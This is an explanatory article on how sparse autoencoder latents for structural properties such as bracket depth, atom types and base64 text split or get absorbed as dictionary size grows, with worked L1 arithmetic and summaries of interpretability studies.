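# How sparse autoencoder features for structural properties change with dictionary size in small models

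## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and structural properties

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network. It represents each snapshot of that activity using a few active units, called latents, from a much larger set called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for something a person can name, such as a closing bracket or an oxygen atom. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with how trained networks compute their outputs.

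The researcher sets the number of latents, or dictionary size, before training. A property that appears as one latent in a small dictionary may appear as several narrower latents in a larger one. This effect is easiest to study with structural properties, which are properties of the input's form that a rule can check, such as how deeply a bracket is nested, what kind of atom a symbol denotes, or which letter a word starts with. Small models trained on brackets, grammars or molecules are well suited to studying this effect, but few researchers have yet varied dictionary size on such models and tracked a single property across sizes.

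### Activations and linear probes

The models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, brackets or atom symbols, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer computes an update to that vector, partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation vector, written $x$ below.

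A single coordinate of a model's activation vector seldom means anything on its own. In the one-layer text model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. This works only if few properties are present at once.

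If a researcher already knows which property to look for, a linear probe will test whether the activations contain it. The researcher labels every token with the true value and fits a linear classifier,

$$f(x) = Wx + b,$$

with one output per possible value. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used probes of this kind to read bracket depth from a one-layer model with 64-dimensional activations. A flexible enough probe might learn the task by itself, so the usual safeguard is a control probe trained on scrambled labels. The gap in accuracy between the real probe and the control is the selectivity. For strings with one kind of bracket the gap was 48.8 percentage points, and for the second of six interleaved kinds 85.8, in figures that Singh takes from earlier work by Tiwari and colleagues.

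Singh then removed the probe's main direction from the final activations. The share of strings that the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions did not lower it. This is decent evidence that the output layer uses the direction. It does not show whether the computation inside the transformer uses it, because Singh did not rerun the earlier steps on the edited activations.

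Probes can also recover properties of molecules. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) labelled each atom with the number of bonds it could still form, from zero to four, and a probe recovered the label with 99.08 percent accuracy. However, probes can only find properties that researchers have chosen to label.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

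An SAE gets no labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs on nothing but activation vectors sampled from language models, and only afterwards looked at what each latent responded to. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a list $z$ with $n$ entries, one per latent, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector:

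$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it contributes when it does. The reconstruction is therefore a sum of directions,

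$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

and training adjusts the weights to shrink the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

Low error alone would be worth little. With more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum, most of them meaningless, so training has to favour sums with few terms. One common method adds a penalty on the total activation, the L1 norm:

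$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser lists but worse reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks activations. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length one and its correct activation is $a$. The SAE then minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so every active latent comes out too weak and any activation below $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. Doubling the length of a direction while halving its activation would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Cunningham and colleagues hold the directions at a fixed length.

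The other common method, TopK, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

TopK avoids the shrinkage, but it uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that lets the number vary from token to token. With an average of 32 active latents per token, this variant reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small more accurately than plain TopK.

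The choice between L1 and TopK can determine whether an SAE yields anything to interpret. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of SAE on small models of three artificial grammars. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the percentage of generated strings that were valid. For a language of two bracket types, the L1 SAEs averaged 0.01 percent or less. The TopK SAEs reached about 50 percent under two of the four normalisation schemes, but only 0.06 percent under another.

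### What the researcher sets and what comes out

Before training, the researcher chooses the layer, the dictionary size, the strength of the sparsity pressure ($\lambda$ or $k$) and the random seed that sets the starting weights. Dictionary size is often given as an expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activations. Sizes vary widely, as the following setups show. The last row comes from *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which studies MolFormer, a published model of molecules.

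| Study | Model | Activation dimension | Dictionary sizes | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer text model | 512 | 512 to 131,072 (1x to 256x) | L1 |
| Menon and colleagues | Two-block grammar models | 128 | 128 to 1,024 (1x to 8x) | L1 and TopK |
| Varadi and colleagues | Six-layer molecule model | 512 | 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 (4x, 8x, 16x) | L1 |
| Kenneth and colleagues | MolFormer | 768 | 3,072 (4x) | TopK, k = 128 |

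Three quantities describe a trained sparse autoencoder: reconstruction error, L0 and the share of dead latents. Gao and colleagues divide reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so that it can be compared across layers and models. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, which has to be measured under an L1 penalty but is set in advance under TopK. Dead latents are those that have stopped firing altogether. Without countermeasures, their share reached 90 percent in some of Gao and colleagues' runs, so the nominal dictionary size can greatly overstate the number of latents in use.

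These numbers don't determine a correct dictionary size. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing error across sizes is unfair because low error is easier to reach with a bigger dictionary. In their limiting case, an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point its own latent, but it would have no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activations, which happens at a much lower $k$ in a small model with 128 dimensions than in one with several thousand.

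### Brackets and molecules

Bracket depth is the simplest structural property with some range to it. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, define the depth at a token as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far, counting the token itself:

```
token   (  (  )  (  (  )  )  )
depth   1  2  1  2  3  2  1  0
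```

When depth is counted after reading each token, an opening bracket and its partner get different depths. The outermost pair has depth 1 at its opening bracket and 0 at its closing bracket. Counting before reading the token changes these values, so two studies of "depth three" may cover different tokens.

Dyck-$k$ is the set of well-nested strings with $k$ kinds of bracket, and a further subscript gives the maximum depth. A counter is enough to determine which tokens may come next when there is only one kind, but with two or more the model must also track the kind of the most recent unclosed bracket. Yao and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate such strings up to any fixed depth by computing the depth in its first layer and using it in the second to find that bracket. This is a reason to look for depth in the activations, although a trained model may have learned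 a different solution.

Molecules need slightly more notation. SMILES writes a molecule as a string by walking along its bonds from atom to atom. Parentheses enclose a branch off the main path, and a repeated digit joins two atoms to close a ring. Cyclohexanol, a ring of six carbons with an oxygen attached, can be written like this, with R under the ring tokens and B under the branch tokens:

```
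C  1  C  C  C  (  O  )  C  C  1
   R           B     B        R
```

In the SMILES string `C1CCC(O)CC1`, the two 1s mark a bond between the first and last carbons, and the oxygen is attached to the fourth. Hydrogens are omitted. Starting at the oxygen instead gives `OC1CCCCC1`, which represents the same molecule without parentheses. Some structural properties, such as branch depth and position, therefore belong to the string, while others, such as atom type and ring membership, belong to the molecule. A latent that seems to track a property of one kind may be tracking a property of the other.

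These strings are valuable because a short program can compute the true value of the property at every token. Ordinary text has no such ground truth, so a person usually guesses a latent's meaning from the passages that activate it. With brackets, one can count exactly how often a supposed depth-three latent fires at depth three, how often it fires elsewhere, and how both numbers change in a larger dictionary. Menon and colleagues' models produced valid strings more than 99 percent of the time, so they must keep track of the grammar in some form. However, the program can't show how a model stores the property. A model could hold depth as a single running quantity, or as a set of thresholds, and still produce perfect brackets.

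### Comparing two dictionaries

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. In an invented example, separate latents for bracket depths three, four and five replace a single latent for "depth three or more". In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent carries the general direction there. For instance, the "three or more" latent might not fire at depth five when a depth-five latent fires instead. A dead latent never fires on a large evaluation sample (Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens). A dense latent fires on a large share of tokens, often defined as more than 10 percent.

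To say that a latent has split or survived, one has to identify it in the other dictionary, and latents carry no names. If both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, their decoder directions live in the same space, and researchers compare them by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each latent's match is whichever latent in the other dictionary scores highest. Varadi and colleagues start from the smaller dictionary and count a latent as recovered if its best match in the larger one exceeds 0.9. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, search the other way: a latent in the larger dictionary counts as novel if nothing in the smaller one comes within a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma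 2 2B, a Google model, after exploratory analysis.

Those thresholds affect whether a split latent counts as recovered. Suppose a latent splits into two, and its old direction lies exactly midway between the new ones. If the new directions have cosine similarity $c$ with each other, each has similarity $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with the old one. At $c = 0.7$ this is 0.92, so the old latent counts as recovered under a 0.9 threshold even though it has split. At $c = 0.5$ it is 0.87, and the old latent counts as lost. Chance matches are also a problem, particularly in small models. Among 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions, the best match to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.3, which is why Varadi and colleagues computed a random baseline.

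Decoder similarity also does not measure when a latent fires. Bricken and colleagues instead compared activations on the same tokens, which works even between two separately trained models. For a structural property such as depth, a more direct check is to tabulate both latents against the true depth and see whether they cover the same cases.

Even with a perfect matching procedure, it would still be unclear what a list of latents shows about the model if the list changes with a setting the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return and smaller dictionaries summarise. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will yield a unique and complete set of indivisible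 units, and they regard the choice of size as subjective.

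## Why a larger dictionary splits a property: bracket depth worked through

A sparse autoencoder can split bracket depth among several latents even if the underlying model stores depth as a single quantity. The following small example shows why, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that an opening bracket at depth $d$, from 1 to 4, gives the activation vector

$$x_d = a\,u + b\,v_d.$$

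The direction $u$ is common to all opening brackets, and $v_1$ to $v_4$ are one direction per depth. All five are perpendicular and have length one. Both $a$ and $b$ are positive. Of the opening brackets, 50 percent are at depth 1, 25 percent at depth 2, 15 percent at depth 3 and 10 percent at depth 4. The SAE also processes other tokens, so we assume its bias is zero and cannot supply the common part $a\,u$.

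### From one latent to four

Start with a very restricted SAE in which one latent fires per token, always at the same strength. Each latent then contributes one fixed vector, so training amounts to sorting the four depths into groups and choosing a vector for each group. The best vector is the average of the group's activations, weighted by frequency. Every activation contains the same $a\,u$, which the average reproduces exactly, and only the depth part leaves an error. For a group whose frequencies $p_d$ add up to $P$, the error is

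$$b^2\Big(P - \frac{\sum p_d^2}{P}\Big).$$

A single latent has to cover all four depths. The squared frequencies, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01, add up to 0.345, so the error is $(1 - 0.345)b^2 = 0.655b^2$. Trying every grouping for larger dictionaries gives the following results.

| Latents | Best grouping of depths | Arithmetic | Error, in units of $b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 together | 1 − 0.345 | 0.655 |
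| 2 | 1 alone; 2, 3 and 4 together | 0.50 − 0.095/0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 alone; 2 alone; 3 and 4 together | 0.25 − 0.0325/0.25 | 0.12 |
| 4 | each depth alone | 0 | 0 |

The common depths separate first and the rare ones last. Merging two depths with frequencies $p$ and $q$ raises the average error by $2pq\,b^2/(p+q)$, which is smallest for the two rarest. Within a merged group, the rare depths also have the largest error. With one latent for all depths, the error is $0.345\,b^2$ on a depth-1 bracket and $1.145\,b^2$ on a depth-4 bracket.

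Depths 3 and 4 share a latent in the three-latent dictionary because they are the two rarest depths, not because they are adjacent. If depths 2 and 4 were the rarest, they would share a latent instead. Deep brackets are usually rare in real strings, so a latent for "depth three or more" may look like evidence that the model orders depths when it only reflects how often each depth occurs.

Fixed strength is a simplification, since a real latent can fire more strongly on some tokens than on others. It matters little here because, with $a = b = 1$, letting the shared latent for depths 3 and 4 vary its strength only lowers the three-latent error from 0.12 to about 0.118.

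### Why the general bracket latent disappears

Four latents can reconstruct the input perfectly, and so can a quite different dictionary of five. We now allow latents to vary in strength and more than one to fire at a time.

- **Fused:** four latents, one for each depth, each pointing along $a\,u + b\,v_d$. One fires per token, with activation $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.
- **Shared:** one latent for $u$, which fires on every opening bracket, and four for $v_1$ to $v_4$. Two fire per token, with activations $a$ and $b$.

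Most people would prefer to read the second, shared dictionary, because it has a latent for "opening bracket" and separate latents for depth. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. With decoder directions of length one, the fused dictionary has an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, while the shared dictionary has an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of $a+b$. For $a=b=1$, the L1 norms are 1.41 and 2. The fused dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though none of its latents fires on all opening brackets.

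The result does not depend on the values of $a$ and $b$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the total of their lengths, so

$$\|x\| = \Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\| \le \sum_i z_i.$$

The activations in an exact reconstruction therefore sum to at least $\|x\|$, and reach that minimum only when every active latent points along $x$, as the fused latents do. The fused latents also have the lower loss when the penalty shrinks activations below the values needed for exact reconstruction. With $a=b=1$, the best total loss is $1.41\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ for the fused latents and $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ for the shared ones. The fused loss is lower at every $\lambda$ up to 2, where the shared latents stop firing.

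Under TopK with $k=1$, only the fused dictionary is exact. With $k=2$, the two dictionaries are equally good on these tokens alone, but the fused one leaves one of the two active features free to represent whatever else the activation contains.

An ordinary encoder can produce the fused latents. For example, the encoder row for depth 3 can respond to $v_3$ alone, so that the latent is inactive at every other depth. Its decoder direction still contributes both $v_3$ and $u$. The general direction $u$ has therefore moved into the decoders of the specific latents.

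A small dictionary can contain general latents for two reasons. First, as in the error calculation above, some depths have to share a latent when there are too few. Second, a latent for every combination of properties requires a larger dictionary. Suppose the model has six kinds of bracket and four depths, and adds a direction for the kind to a direction for the depth. Separate latents for kind and depth number $6+4=10$, but fused latents, one for each combination, number $6 \times 4 = 24$. An SAE with only a dozen latents available for opening brackets cannot hold the complete fused set. An SAE with at least 24 can, and using the fused set lowers its L1 penalty.

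Matching latents by decoder direction can miss this change. With $a=b=1$, the single latent in the smallest dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the fused depth-1 latent. That is high enough to count the single latent as recovered, although the fused latent fires on only half of the opening brackets.

### Absorption as an incomplete split

Between the shared and the fused dictionary lie mixtures, in which a general latent survives but has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analysed a pair of features in which the child never occurs without the parent. In bracket terms, the parent $f_1$ is "opening bracket" and the child $f_2$ is "depth 4". They wrote down a family of SAEs with a dial $\delta$ that runs from 0, where each latent has its own feature, to 1, where the child's latent has taken over the parent's direction entirely:

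| | Encoder reads | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On a token with both features, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is exact for any $\delta$. The average L1 penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ is the share with the parent alone. This penalty falls as $\delta$ grows, so more absorption always lowers the loss.

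The proof slightly overstates the benefit of absorption, because it lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises. If that length is fixed at 1, the sparsity penalty on a token with both features becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1. The conclusion holds because the penalty still falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the proof covers only this one family of SAEs, with perpendicular features and no biases, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs.

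Toy SAEs do learn to fuse a parent feature with its child when trained. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four known features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latent for the parent stopped firing wherever the child was present. The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) reports that on tokens with both features, one latent fired at 1.42 and the parent's latent did not fire. A single latent representing both features would be expected to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

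In the same post, when the parent feature varied slightly in strength, its latent still fired on tokens with both features, but at about 0.2 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the parent feature was weak. A fused latent has a fixed ratio of parent to child, so the parent's latent fires faintly to correct it. When the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 on tokens with both features at a penalty coefficient of 0.005, and did not fire at 0.02. This case is relevant to brackets because closing brackets have depths too. If a model marks opening and closing brackets with the same depth directions, "depth 4" is no longer a strict child of "opening bracket".

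Tying the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent reads the same direction it adds, removed absorption in these toy models. The parent's latent then cannot have a gap, because it reads only its own direction. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents* (2024), reports that tied SAEs still absorb in toy settings with fewer latents than features, and appeared to do the same when trained on Gemma 2 2B.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a stronger conclusion from a more general condition, which every pair of latents must meet at the minimum of the L1 loss. Roughly, when one latent is off, the other must still take a wide enough range of values. A parent and child fail this condition because whenever "opening bracket" is off, "depth 4" is off too and has no range. Such a pair is stable only if the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore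 either gives each depth its own latent or uses the general latent to cover only the depths that have none. On this account, absorption is ordinary splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". The two-latent dictionary in the first table fits this description, with one latent for depth 1 and one for opening brackets at every other depth.

Dorrell's argument assumes that activations can take any non-negative values, ignoring any limits the encoder imposes, and his condition is necessary but not sufficient. He checked the condition on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents and found no violation among 14 million pairs. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a pair can pass if the child fires without the parent on a single token. *C2R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the per-token objective, because training sums the loss over individual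 tokens and nothing in it rewards using the same latent on every opening bracket.

### Composed features, or the wrong list of features

The example was built from $u$ and $v_d$, but the SAE returned fused latents instead. A dispute over an earlier toy model shows why these are not necessarily a mistake.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 forum post by Anders, Neo and colleagues, describes an experiment on data with two pairs of features, analogous to two colours and two shapes. Each data point had one feature from each pair. A tiny model compressed these points into two dimensions, and the researchers trained SAEs on the result. The SAEs mostly found combinations, the equivalent of "green circle", instead of the four original features. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not reliably help. When features appeared singly 75 percent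 of the time, more runs found the original features, but still not reliably.

A commenter objected that both features always had equal strength in the first dataset, so every point lay on a diagonal of the plane. Latents along the diagonals have a sparsity penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, compared with 2 for latents along the original axes, as in the bracket example with $a=b=1$. Judged by the activations alone, the diagonals were the features. Anders agreed that this dataset did not contain the features he had said it did.

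The objection also applies to the brackets. An SAE receives only the four activation vectors, which can be described equally well as a common direction plus a depth direction or as four directions with pairwise cosine similarity 0.5. Evidence for one description over the other would have to come from elsewhere, such as a later layer that reads $u$ and ignores depth. The L1 argument therefore shows that a general latent can vanish even if the model has a general direction, but not that the model has one.

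Anders and colleagues also noted that their case was special, because two sets of $n$ features have $2n$ members and $n^2$ combinations, and both numbers are 4 when $n=2$. They expected SAEs to recover the original features when $n$ is large and each combination is rare, but had not tested this. Their expectation agrees with the count of 10 latents against 24 above, as long as the dictionary stays small.

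### Depth along a straight line

So far, each depth has had its own direction. A model could instead store depth as one quantity, with activation $x_d = c\,d\,w$ for a single direction $w$. One latent along $w$, firing at strength $c\,d$, then reconstructs every depth exactly. Its L1 penalty equals $\|x_d\|$, and no dictionary can achieve a lower one. Extra latents therefore bring no improvement, and a single latent represents depth at any dictionary size.

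Now add the common part back, so that the line no longer passes through the origin:

$$x_d = a\,u + c\,d\,w.$$

The model still stores depth as one quantity, but the four activations lie in four different directions from the origin. With $a=c=1$, the losses are as follows.

| Depth | Latents for $u$ and $w$ | One latent per depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.12 |
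| Average, weighted by frequency | 2.85 | 2.15 |

Depth-specific latents again give a lower loss, but the advantage of a complete split is much smaller than before. Two latents that point along the activations for depths 1 and 4 can reproduce the two middle depths by mixing, with an average loss of 2.18. Using four latents lowers the average by only another 0.03.

Whether a latent can fire at a single depth also depends on the encoder. In an L1-trained SAE, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's components is positive. Along a straight line, that sum can only rise or fall steadily with depth, so the latent can fire above or below some depth but never at depth 2 alone. In a TopK SAE, a latent's sum only has to be among the $k$ largest, which can happen at a single depth. With $k=1$ and four latents, a TopK SAE can have one latent for each depth whether the depths lie on the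 offset line or have separate directions, so finding four clean depth latents doesn't distinguish between the two.

The bias could in principle remove the offset. If it equalled $a\,u$, the line would pass through the SAE's origin and one latent would be enough. Dorrell shows that, for near-perfect reconstruction, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The median equals the offset only if most of the data lie there. Exactly half of the tokens in a balanced string are opening brackets, so there is no reason to expect an SAE trained on all the tokens to have its bias there.

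### Depth along a curve

A property can also lie along a curve, which an SAE can keep splitting into more features as its dictionary grows. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues define features that need more than one dimension and can't be broken down into parts that are independent or never occur together. They found such features in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B.

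Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle. Two pairs of opposite latents are enough to reconstruct every point, yet the loss kept falling as they added latents, and levelled off only once the circle was using dozens. Each latent covered a short arc, an arrangement they call tiling. The L1 bound explains why the extra latents lowered the loss. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the code for a point midway between two of them has an L1 norm of $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. An ordinary encoder can produce this tiling because a straight cut through a circle separates one arc from the rest, whereas no single cut can isolate the middle of a line.

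Latents spent on a curve are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents, and the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is simply on or off, one latent each is enough, and a larger dictionary picks up more features in order of frequency. Suppose instead that frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, the number of discovered features still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, it grows only as

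$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

because refining a common curve keeps paying better than a first latent for a rare feature. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. A single curve can be enough. In one of their simulations the most frequent feature was a curve of this kind and all others were on or off, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. For a bracket model, the analogous worry would be a large dictionary that covers depth ever more finely and still has no latent for some rare structure.

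Whether real SAEs behave like this is an open question, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Their best evidence against it is that tiling stopped early, at about two latents per dimension, when the toy data points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. This seems to conflict with Dorrell's finding that a wide enough dictionary ends up with a latent for every separate direction in the data, measured from the bias. The difference is probably due to the encoder. Dorrell lets each latent take the best activation for each point, whereas a real latent with a fixed threshold covers a wider arc for points farther from the centre, which disrupts the tiling.

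The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't settle the question either. The $\beta$ estimate of 0.05 comes from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the center. Michaud and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how fast the firing rates of latents fall with rank in SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. That range is doubtful, because they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also looked for the near-parallel latents that tiling should produce. They found few in the Gemma SAEs, and where they examined the closest pairs, one of the two latents was dead.

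### Telling the geometries apart

Depth-specific latents can come from separate depth directions, an offset line or a curve. Finding out which a model has requires examining its raw activations.

The accuracy of a linear probe for depth can't show whether the depths lie on a straight line or have separate directions. Even if every depth has its own perpendicular direction, the dot product with the single direction $v_1 + 2v_2 + 3v_3 + 4v_4$ is exactly $b\,d$. An ordinal regression, which fits one direction with ordered cut-off points between the depths, would therefore succeed on either geometry. Comparing it with a classifier that has a separate direction for each depth, after removing the ordinal direction from the activations, distinguishes the two. The classifier falls to chance if the depths lie on a straight line, because no information about depth remains, but it can still tell all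 four depths apart if they have separate directions.

The average activation at each depth gives a simpler check. On any straight line, whether or not it passes through the origin, the average for depth 2 lies exactly halfway between those for depths 1 and 3. With separate directions, it misses the halfway point by $1.22\,b$, and on a gentle curve it misses it slightly. The intercept of the fitted line shows whether the line passes through the origin. A real model would also require comparing brackets at similar positions, because deep brackets cannot occur at the very start of a string and the classifier might detect position instead of depth.

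The closest real example of this is from a much larger model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted the main directions of variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations for properties such as temperature, colour and day of the week, and found smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly. Unlike the plots, this result is evidence that the model uses the geometry.

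They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. None represented the curves compactly. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that tracked the decade, with considerable overlap. In a test on days, colours and temperature, the cosine similarity of decoder directions failed to show which latents belonged to the same property, while patterns of joint firing did better. In the bracket example, decoder directions would reveal the geometry. With $a=b=c=1$, the latents for depths 3 and 4 have cosine similarity 0.5 if depths have separate directions and 0.997 if they lie on the offset line. The results on Llama suggest that a trained SAE may not give such clean values.

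## Splitting measured in language models: encoded text and first letters

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training sparse autoencoders of different sizes on activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer text model. These neurons process each token separately, after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. The splits the team traced come mostly from three of the smaller dictionaries, which have 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

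### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

The three base64 latents looked like a fault at first. The researchers had already studied one in detail and shown that it responded to base64, but it didn't fire on some base64 strings, and the other two seemed redundant. To find out whether the split was meaningful, they compared when each latent fired and which next tokens it promoted.

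Together, the three latents seemed to cover the same tokens as the old one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two promoted largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent promoted further digits much less. This is because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, puts neighbouring digits into one token, so an 8 followed by a 9 becomes the single token 89. The model has learned that after a token of digits, the next token is unlikely to be digits.

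This difference in predictions is good evidence that the split is more than an artefact, because SAE training uses only the model's activations, not its predictions. The evidence is good mainly because the difference has an explanation, since differences in predictions can also be noise. For example, Bricken and colleagues compared two latents, from separately trained transformers, that both fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the full list of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects on all other tokens were small and unrelated.

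The third base64 latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token `ICAgICAg`, which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the strings that activated each latent most, and only those for the third latent contained stretches of ordinary ASCII text. Training the SAE revealed this distinction between encoded text and other encoded data without anyone looking for it, which is an advantage of SAEs over probes.

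The evidence for this distinction is weaker, however, because it comes from each latent's strongest activations, and the others may look different. A program could decode every base64 string in the data and count how often each latent fires on each kind. The categories also overlap, since `ICAgICAg` consists entirely of letters. If the letter latent doesn't fire on that string, its label omits an exception that a list of top examples would not show.

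Some of these findings replicate across models. A base64 latent appeared so consistently that Bricken and colleagues used it to check whether a training run had worked. They also compared the 4,096-latent dictionary with one trained on a second transformer, which differed from the first only in its random seed. The median latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other. They suggest that some of the poor matches arose because the two dictionaries had split the same feature in different ways.

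### Splitting as a closer view of the same features

Splitting also explained some odd latents in the smallest dictionary. Several fired on every instance of one particular token, such as a P at the start of a word, even though the model can learn what usually follows a P without using its MLP neurons. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many P latents, each for a different context and with different predictions. They concluded that the small dictionary had merged many features into one, and that the model had never had a single P feature. They identified the finer latents by hand instead of by a similarity score, so this example depends more on judgement.

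For technical writing, they did use a score. They calculated the cosine similarity between two latents' activations, first on only the tokens where one latent fired and then on only those where the other did, and linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4. Latents both split and merged between smaller and larger dictionaries, so the links did not form a tree, although latents in the larger dictionaries were more specific overall. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator", while a finer one for "the" in machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

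Based on these cases, they conjectured that small dictionaries summarise an idealised set of features. They suggested that the model's features form clusters, whose members point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. If so, dictionary size matters less than it seems.

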